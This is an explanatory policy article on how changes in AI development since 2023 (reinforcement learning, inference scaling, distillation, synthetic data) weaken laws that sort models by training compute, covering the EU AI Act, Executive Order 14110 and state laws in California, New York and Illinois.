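# AI safety measures that lose force when the way AI is built changes

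## How AI models are built and how that has changed since 2023

AI safety measures are the laws, company practices and technical steps that governments and developers use to try to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. Legislators and companies drew up many of them in 2023 and 2024, when nearly all the strongest AI models were built the same way. A company collected an enormous amount of human-written text, trained a larger model on it than anyone had trained before, did so in a few big data centres, and kept the finished model on its own servers. Developers have since changed several parts of this method. Some safety measures relied heavily on it, and how much force each has lost depends on details of how a model is built.

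### From raw text to a working model

The models discussed here are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Each consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given some text, the model uses these numbers to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) divides the life of such a model into pretraining, post-training and deployment.

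Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains it with a text that begins "The sky is". An untrained model might give "blue" a probability of 0.001 per cent. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights to make "blue" more likely. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. Engineers track progress with the pretraining loss, which is the average of −log p over text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss means better predictions.

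Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the journalist Timothy B. Lee in December 2024 that raw models are mostly autocomplete. They may respond to a question with another question. Lee's co-host, Dean Ball, remembered trying the early model GPT-2 on municipal zoning codes. He had to write the opening of each answer for the model to continue, and eventually the output would drift towards the tone of a Reddit commenter.

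Post-training is all the training after pretraining. Instruction tuning keeps the next-token objective but uses questions with good answers instead of general text. Preference tuning pushes the model towards the kind of answer that people rate higher. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task such as solving a maths problem or writing code, a checker scores the result, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

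A score carries much less information than a correct answer, according to a calculation by Dwarkesh. If the model has probability p of being right, the correct answer supplies −log₂ p bits of information, while a bare "right" or "wrong" supplies at most −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits. For a task that the model gets right once in a thousand tries, that is about 10 bits against about 0.01. When the model is right half the time, both supply one bit. A single attempt can also run to tens of thousands of tokens before it receives a score. Reinforcement learning is therefore worthwhile only when pretraining has already produced a model that succeeds fairly often. Consistent with this, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that GPT-4 could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning, and that this prompted the company to train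 for it deliberately.

Running the finished model is called inference. It also uses computation, for every user and every token, but for years it was little more than an operating expense. Ord compares the old economics to those of software, with a large upfront cost and a small cost for each additional customer.

### Scaling laws and the size of a training run

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and several colleagues showed that language models improve along a smooth power law as they grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how size and data trade off, and fitted the loss L with this formula:

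L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens; A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the runs. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. For example, nobody who doesn't know Bob can know how "Bob's favourite colour is" ends. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the data grows. Both shrink ever more slowly, so each further reduction in loss takes a multiple of the parameters or data that the previous one took.

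The unit of cost is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training takes roughly six of them per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction, which gives a simple estimate of training compute, C:

C = 6 × N × D

Pretraining a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who knows the parameter and token counts can calculate this figure, but it doesn't include the compute used for reinforcement learning.

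With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a bigger model or train on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that loss is lowest when model size and data grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher using the same compute, and this balance has been called "Chinchilla" ever since.

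Developers now often exceed the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters on purpose. The worked example above uses more than 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the Chinchilla figure. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training a small model far past the optimum wastes some training compute but produces a model that is cheap to run.

The scaling laws relate compute to loss. Lower loss also tends to bring more useful abilities, but that relationship is looser. Pachocki lists the abilities that appeared as OpenAI's loss fell (coherent paragraphs with GPT-2, fluent conversation with GPT-3.5) and stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss. Still, for several years both relationships held well enough that the biggest training run usually produced the most capable model. Ord cites an estimate by the research group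 Epoch AI that the compute used to pretrain language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. Training compute thus became an easily measured proxy for capability, and several laws use it to decide which models face extra duties. But algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, steadily reduces the compute that a given capability requires.

### What developers changed, 2024 to 2026

During 2024 the leading companies more or less stopped releasing bigger models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published that December, notes that Anthropic had released the small and medium versions of Claude 3.5 but not the promised large one, Opus, and that Google had released no new large model since Gemini 1.0 Ultra a year earlier. Press reports described disappointment inside OpenAI with Orion, the intended successor to GPT-4. Also in December, Ilya Sutskever,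 a co-founder of OpenAI, told a large machine-learning conference that the pretraining era was ending because the internet's text was running out. Lambert made the narrower claim that only the fast scaling on internet text was over. SemiAnalysis rejected this pessimism altogether, reporting that Opus had trained well and that Anthropic had found a better use for it than selling it.

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A chart from the announcement, which Ord reproduces, shows o1's score on a hard mathematics test rising both with more reinforcement learning during training and with more computation spent on the question itself. Inference scaling means improving performance by letting a model use more computation while it works on a task. According to Ord, o3, which OpenAI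 unveiled that December, could use 10,000 times as much compute as the small o1-mini. The gains eventually flatten out, and researchers disagree about how much training a given amount of inference can replace.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples from people. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that this training raised the experimental model R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, about level with a version of o1. Majority voting, a simple form of inference scaling in which the model tries a problem many times and its most common answer counts, raised the score to 86.7 per cent.

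Developers then put more compute into reinforcement learning. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on it as on pretraining for Grok 4, released in July 2025, although Ord doubts that the company gained much from it. Three months later, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) described the field as more art than science and proposed a formula for predicting the results of larger runs from smaller ones, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. Gains have continued since. During reinforcement learning, the larger of the two models in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* report (2026) went from 58.4 to 72.6 on a software-engineering test.

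Progress on benchmarks sped up over the same period. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of many tests has risen almost twice as fast since about April 2024. The speed-up began some months before o1, so reasoning models can't be the whole explanation. A companion analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, adds that the tests lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

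Pachocki leans towards the view that reinforcement learning brings out abilities already present from pretraining rather than creating new ones. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where the value of every move can be checked. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on human games and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured, but on hard ones it could raise the probability of correct moves that had been almost absent. A model's pretraining loss predicted its performance after reinforcement learning quite well. However, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose as budgets grew, from 5 to 32 per cent of the total for a model of 20 million parameters. A check on a single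 mathematics model also supported the value of longer pretraining, but it is unknown whether the best split for these small chess models carries over to models thousands of times larger.

Developers can also pass ability from one model to another through distillation, which means training a model on another's outputs so that it acquires much of the other's skill. This takes much less compute than developing the skill the first time. DeepSeek distilled R1, the finished successor to R1-Zero, into several smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts DeepSeek's comparison of two models with 32 billion parameters, in which the distilled model scored 72.6 on AIME 2024 and the one trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0.

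Synthetic data is training data that AI models have written or rewritten. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic found its large model Opus was better used to write training data for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's attempts. This made commercial sense, since Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet. According to Ord, when answers can be checked, a reasoning model produces large numbers of proofs and programs, software tests them, and the good ones go into the next model's training set.

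Inference scaling and distillation can be combined in a loop. A developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way in 2017. After 36 hours of training, it was better than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. As of October 2025, Ord knew of no company that had made the full loop work for language models, and he thought it might stall after a few rounds.

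The remaining change is in who has the finished models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run the model and alter it. Meta and others had published weights for years. Four months after o1 appeared, DeepSeek published the weights of a reasoning model that roughly matched it on many mathematics and reasoning tests (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025), along with six distilled versions, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. Other developers, many of them Chinese, have continued to release strong open-weight models since.

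Pretraining continued throughout this period. The International AI Safety Report, in a February 2026 summary reprinted by the blog barnoldlaw (2026), attributes recent gains to techniques applied after initial training but notes that developers were still training larger models. Pretraining seems to have picked up again in 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reads the company's published losses as nearly flat for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, when most of the improvement came from post-training, and then as falling steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Pachocki credits the fall mainly to long-running investments in research and compute. Mowshowitz also quotes Ord, who suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

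### What makes a measure stranded

In early 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were largely assuming that bigger pretraining runs are the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. A stranded measure is a safety measure that is still in place or still proposed but has lost much of its effect because developers now build AI differently. The term does not cover rules that are ineffective because they were weak from the start or because nobody enforces them.

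Measures can lose force in different ways, and it matters which. Sometimes a measure misses more than it used to. For example, if smaller models kept getting stronger, a rule that covered only models above a certain size would miss more dangerous models, even if no one were trying to evade it. Regulators may be able to repair such a rule by lowering the size threshold.

Avoidance is different because it is deliberate. If a rule counts the computation used in one stage of development, and a developer can get the same result by using more computation in another, changing the threshold achieves little and the rule has to cover more stages. Showing avoidance also requires stronger evidence, because a workaround that is possible in theory may be too expensive for anyone to use.

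In other cases, what the measure covers stops mattering. A company may guard a secret perfectly and still gain nothing once everyone can get an equivalent for free. The measure still works as intended, and adjusting it would not help.

Several of these problems can affect one measure at once, and none of them need be permanent. Practice changed within about two years and could change back. Ord points out that good synthetic data might remove the data shortage that slowed pretraining. The old kind of scaling would then resume, and measures built around large pretraining runs would recover some of their force without anyone amending them.

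## Laws that sort models by training compute

Compute thresholds are the clearest example of law shaped by the old way of building models. Each sets an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The United States adopted one by executive order in 2023, and the European Union enacted one in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own.

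### Why lawmakers chose compute

In 2023, lawmakers worried that future AI models would have dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with making a biological weapon. They needed a law that identified those models in advance. Because safety testing is slow and expensive, the law also had to exempt the many start-ups and university labs whose models were never likely to be dangerous.

Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is the best available measure for sorting models. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and has to anyway to budget for a large run, which uses tens of thousands of chips. The cloud company that supplies the chips can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Cheating is also difficult, because with the same architecture and training method, using less compute produces a weaker model. A test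 score is easier to manipulate, because a developer can make a model do badly on the test without removing the underlying ability.

Training with more compute also costs more. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26, assuming a low rental price and excluding staff and experiments. Developers who cannot spend that much do not have to consider the law. Their protection from it weakens slowly, because the number of operations a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

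Training compute correlates only loosely with loss, as does loss with capability and capability with risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, so they propose using a compute threshold as an initial filter. Under their proposal, a developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and examine the model closely, and the safeguards required would depend on the results. If the model turned out to be harmless, the developer could drop the precautions.

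Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to trigger further scrutiny or duties. The US Environmental Protection Agency does a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although that number isn't meant to mark the point at which a platform becomes dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likewise concludes that compute should trigger scrutiny and that the trigger needs a way to be updated.

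### The American order and the European Act

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10^23. Developers had to tell the government about their current and planned training, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

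The general threshold was meant for future models. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above it as of July 2024, though one biological model had probably passed the lower threshold. They were unsure that a biological threshold made sense. Researchers know little about scaling laws for specialised biological tools, and data quality matters more for these tools than for general models. The tools also need about a hundred times less compute, so a low threshold could cover many laboratories. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, but the 10^26 figure remained in use in state law.

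The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets its main threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with more compute than this is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, which can mean before training begins. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

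A developer may contest the presumption by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but it bears the burden of proof and can't meet it by pointing to safeguards. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models above it. Of the laws described here, the European one therefore comes closest to the filter that Heim and Koessler had in mind.

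A second European compute threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. The threshold is indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech doesn't count as general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while a sufficiently versatile model can count below 10^23.

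The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as the typical training compute for a model with a billion parameters. A model of that size trained at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would need only 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP (6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10). One of the Commission's examples has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than 21,000 per parameter. Its training compute comes to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

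These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. An amending regulation in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the rules for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In October it was reviewing answers about safety and security measures from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The questions did not imply that any of the companies had broken the law.

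### Three American states

California's first attempt, SB 1047, combined a threshold of 10^26 training operations with a training cost of at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote. A year later he signed *California SB 53* (2025), which uses the same compute threshold. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the new bill as much narrower and focused on transparency.

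SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold must publish a short transparency report when releasing it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. A violation can cost them up to $1 million. The Act does not set a level of risk at which a developer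 must withhold a model.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the final version uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. An earlier version had a second tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, probably because DeepSeek-R1 had alarmed legislators. They later removed that tier, so the final Act does not try to cover small models. CSIS suggests they saw that naming one technique would miss small, powerful models made in other ways.

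Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law also uses a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a $500 million revenue test. According to the legal news site Mondaq, it is the first of the state laws to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in January 2028.

Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The European threshold of 10^25 therefore covered about six times as many models as the American thresholds of 10^26. Mondaq cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

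### What counts towards the total

When pretraining used nearly all the compute, what else a law counted made little difference. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining alone. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and 14 per cent in the largest language-model case they knew of. Developers also repeat fine-tuning so often that constant recounting would be a nuisance. Heim and Koessler added that the scaling laws describe pretraining compute, so there was no empirical basis for regulating a combined total.

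Lawmakers mostly ignored this advice, and later events have supported their choice. xAI reportedly spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4, in which case counting only pretraining would have missed half the total. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A developer that uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and the same again for reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the law's threshold, although neither stage would alone.

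The European count is broader still. The Act refers to the cumulative compute used to enhance a model before deployment, and names pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. As a general rule, the Commission's guidelines tell developers to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. (For the lower line of 10^23, only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts.)

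The guidelines also leave several things out:

- making synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data
- training the parent model in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score attempts during reinforcement learning
- evaluations, and research that improves the model only through what people learn from it

The exclusion for distillation matters most here. Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters using 10^26 FLOP, has it write a trillion tokens, and trains a small model on them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the company must add 2 × 10^12 × 10^12, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP, to the small model's total, but not the 10^26 FLOP used to train the large model. The small model can gain much of the large model's ability while its total stays well below 10^25 FLOP. The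 rule is practical, since a developer may not know how much compute went into somebody else's model, but it leaves a gap where developers now do a lot of their work.

SB 53 does not mention synthetic data. Its definition lists what the compute total "shall include", so a court could decide that items not on the list also count, but a developer could reasonably argue that making training data is a separate activity from training. The same model might therefore have a higher official compute total under EU rules than under California's.

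Under another European test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

Compute figures are approximate. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, which is tolerable when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how hard it can be to estimate compute for complex architectures and to verify training runs, particularly undeclared ones.

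### Hooker's objection and the replies

In a July 2024 paper on the limits of compute thresholds, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so a fixed threshold may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied within months that she had neglected the purpose of the thresholds. The uncertainty would be a serious fault if the thresholds were used to measure risk, but compute needs only a rough relationship to risk to be useful as a filter.

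Her point about change is harder to answer. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by ten in about two and a half years. If that rate held, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would have taken about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the European threshold.

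Regulators can change a compute threshold, but they disagree on whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but they also let more small companies build capable models, and a lower threshold would burden the firms it was supposed to spare. Experience might show that models just above the threshold are harmless, which would be a reason to raise it. France and Germany wanted the European threshold raised to help local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing it, although tens of models were expected to cross it within months.

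Defenders of compute thresholds argue mainly that the alternatives are worse. Heim and Koessler made a first-pass rating of eleven possible metrics, using their own judgement. Compute got only a medium mark for its correlation with risk, behind capability tests and direct estimates of risk. But it was the only metric available before development that also scored high for ease of measurement, resistance to cheating, outside verification and correlation with cost. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. The number of users is usually unknown until after release, when it may be too late. "Effective compute", which adjusts the raw figure for better algorithms, has no agreed definition.

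Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written the month after Newsom's veto, argues that compute thresholds provide a cheap first filter for deciding which models to test. Without one, every new model would need dangerous-capability tests, which OpenAI or Google could afford but most start-ups could not. The article concedes that o1 had weakened the link between training compute and capability, and suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even inference.

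This is a good argument for having a filter, and in 2024 it was probably enough to justify using compute as the filter. But the filter handles false positives much better than false negatives. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold does some unnecessary testing and, in Europe, can contest the classification. A dangerous model below the threshold never gets the closer examination that was supposed to correct for a crude proxy. The EU can still designate such a model if someone notices it. SB 53 gives California no equivalent power, although its preamble states that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks.

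The laws depend on the assumption that a model below the compute threshold is less capable than one above it, which was usually true up to 2024. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that pretraining might one day matter less, but expected any such shift to be gradual. They also thought it unlikely that improvements after pretraining would let a model catch up with one pretrained on orders of magnitude more compute. Inference scaling, which none of these laws counts, and a 2026 disclosure about Anthropic's Claude models have since tested those expectations.

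## Whether inference can replace training compute

If a developer can train a modest model and compensate by letting it think for longer, a threshold on training compute will sort models poorly by capability. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, made this argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) and published a more cautious version that October.

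Ord distinguishes two uses of the extra inference. At deployment, the finished model uses it to answer questions. This doesn't change the weights, so a regulator can no longer judge how well the model will perform from the size of its training run. During training, the company has a model work for a long time on many problems and then trains another model on the results. The new model's weights retain the benefit of this inference, which some laws count towards training compute.

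### Ord's example

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk. According to Ord, if that model used 10,000 times more inference, it might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, which is above every threshold in force. A rule of thumb in the Forethought essay gives nearly the same answer:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference

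Increasing inference by a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, would be worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude more pretraining, so the model would perform as if its developer had trained it with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Earlier research suggested that ten times more inference is worth between three and ten times more pretraining, and the 0.7 comes from the middle of that range.

A user could scale up inference by a factor of 100,000 for only a handful of important tasks and run the model normally the rest of the time. Ord also thought that OpenAI's deep research tool, built on o3, might already outperform a system pretrained on 10^26 FLOP while technically falling below that line.

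In February he wrote that this threatened to break the approach of using training-compute thresholds. By October he thought it complicated the approach but that regulators need not abandon it. He pointed out that heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be those that use a lot of compute. Some later writers still hold the stronger view. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, holds that models below the thresholds can match frontier capability when given extended inference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", and gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training FLOP in one design and only 10^24 in another that relies on inference.

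### What a saving in training costs

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated how much compute in training or inference can substitute for compute in the other in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, written for Epoch AI more than a year before o1. They looked at several techniques that let a developer move compute between the two stages.

Repeated sampling is the easiest of these methods to understand. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a programming problem on each try. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on each try. With a thousand tries, the chance is 63 per cent, and with ten thousand, success is almost certain. The user still has to find the correct program among the failures. An automatic test can do that easily for code, but most work has no such test.

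That is why the exchange rate depends so much on the task. Villalobos and Atkinson expected roughly the following:

| Kind of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in inference per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need particular facts or skills | about 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | about 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
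| Tasks where checking is cheap and failed attempts cost little | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1 million times |

Ansari's example, a saving of two orders of magnitude, fits the middle row. Ord's saving of three orders of magnitude appears only in the bottom row, and it requires more inference compute than he assumed. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen savings that large only in programming and formal mathematics, and they had little confidence even in that figure because they had extended their curve over twice the range of their data. When they assumed that a user could submit only ten of the model's attempts for checking, the most that could be saved was one order of magnitude of training compute, in exchange for about 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute. More attempts after that didn't help.

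They doubted that many economically important tasks would be easy to check, but named chip design and hacking as possible exceptions. An intruder usually finds out immediately whether an attack has worked, which makes hacking an awkward exception for a safety law.

### Measurements from reasoning models

The 2023 estimates rest on older systems, including game-playing programs and an early code generator. Ruiloba Portilla made new estimates using recent language models in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026). He did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has a stake in the results because it has proposed an international agreement built on compute thresholds.

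He took published test runs from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and matched them with Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute. The tests covered graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and reasoning over long documents. For each test, he sorted the runs into eight bands by how many tokens the model generated, and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then repeated this for models grouped by training compute and by release date.

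In every half-year period with enough data, scores rose with the number of tokens and then flattened. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a similar pattern mathematically, in which accuracy grows linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and their scores generally levelled off at higher token counts. The gain per additional token showed no consistent trend. Models trained with more compute also scored higher at any given token budget.

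To estimate how much inference compute is needed to replace training compute, Ruiloba Portilla compared how many tokens models in different training bands needed to score 70 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is about 14.4 times 111,300, a difference of 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for ordinary language tasks, so the error doesn't change his conclusion, but the corrected figure makes inference a somewhat better substitute for training than he says.

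Token counts overstate the extra compute that smaller models need at inference, because a smaller model does less computation per token. If both groups of models kept to Chinchilla's balance of model size and training data, the 10^24 models would have about a third as many parameters, and their 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as much compute. This correction is rough because real models depart from that balance. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges the imprecision, and also that the data are limited and biased towards science and other checkable subjects, and that the training figures for closed models are mostly guesses.

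Another problem with his general curves is that they compare different models, and a heavily trained model may score higher partly because it is newer and had better post-training. He partly avoids this by comparing gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train, and users can set either to low, medium or high reasoning effort.

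The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but how much each model gained from thinking longer varied widely across tests. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much per additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools while dealing with a customer, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests, perhaps because the smaller one could already do most of the tasks in the easier tests.

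Ruiloba Portilla's slopes suggest that inference substitutes for training less effectively on harder and longer tasks, although his closing discussion says the opposite. If a small model gains less from each token on a hard task, thinking longer won't close the gap with a large model that is also thinking longer. This gives some support to the thresholds, since the abilities that lawmakers worry about are mostly hard ones. But each slope comes from only two effort settings on two models.

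### Whether performance levels off first

In Ord's example, inference has to replace three orders of magnitude of training compute, from 10^24 to 10^27. At an exchange rate of 1.16 orders of inference per order of training, this takes 3.48 orders, or about 3,000 times more inference. At a rate of 1.4, it takes 4.2 orders, or about 16,000 times more. Ord's figure of 10,000 lies between these, so his ratio is reasonable, though it depends on the rate staying the same over a span three times as long as the one Ruiloba Portilla measured.

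The disagreement is over whether a 10^24 model can use that much inference before its performance levels off. On GPQA-Diamond, it would need over 300 million tokens, which is 3,000 times the larger models' 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla's curves flatten well before that point, and he concludes that a given amount of training limits how much inference can add. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* similarly describes a trade-off that works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

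Ord accepted that performance levels off with current techniques but expected companies to raise that limit quickly. In February he cited a chart of scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, on which OpenAI's models kept improving as compute per task rose 10,000-fold. The chart combines several models. o1-mini and o1-preview scored between 8 and 13 per cent, versions of o1 between 25 and 32, and versions of o3 between 76 and 88. Most of the rise therefore came from switching to a model with different training. Within o3, more compute added 12 points.

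Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains why training might limit what inference can achieve. More reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference, largely because they learn to use longer outputs well. If so, the 10,000-fold increase is available only to models with the right training, and most of the laws count the compute used in that training.

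This evidence doesn't fully settle whether inference can replace training compute. Ruiloba Portilla looked at single runs of each test and left out repeated sampling with filtering, the technique for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings. On work that a computer can check, a small model given thousands of attempts may perform much better than his curves suggest. For other work, savings of three orders of magnitude look out of reach for now.

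A much smaller substitution would still matter in law. A European developer that stopped training just short of 10^25 FLOP would need to make up only one order of magnitude to match a model trained with just under 10^26. On Ruiloba Portilla's figures, that takes 14 to 25 times as many tokens, well within what reasoning models already use. How much this weakens a threshold depends on its purpose. If the aim is to identify the most advanced models of the day, as in the European definition, the ranking stays the same because the models above the threshold can use more inference compute too. But a threshold meant to catch any model that could help someone make a biological weapon is in effect one or two orders of magnitude too high, regardless of what other models can do, and a regulator could fix this by lowering it.

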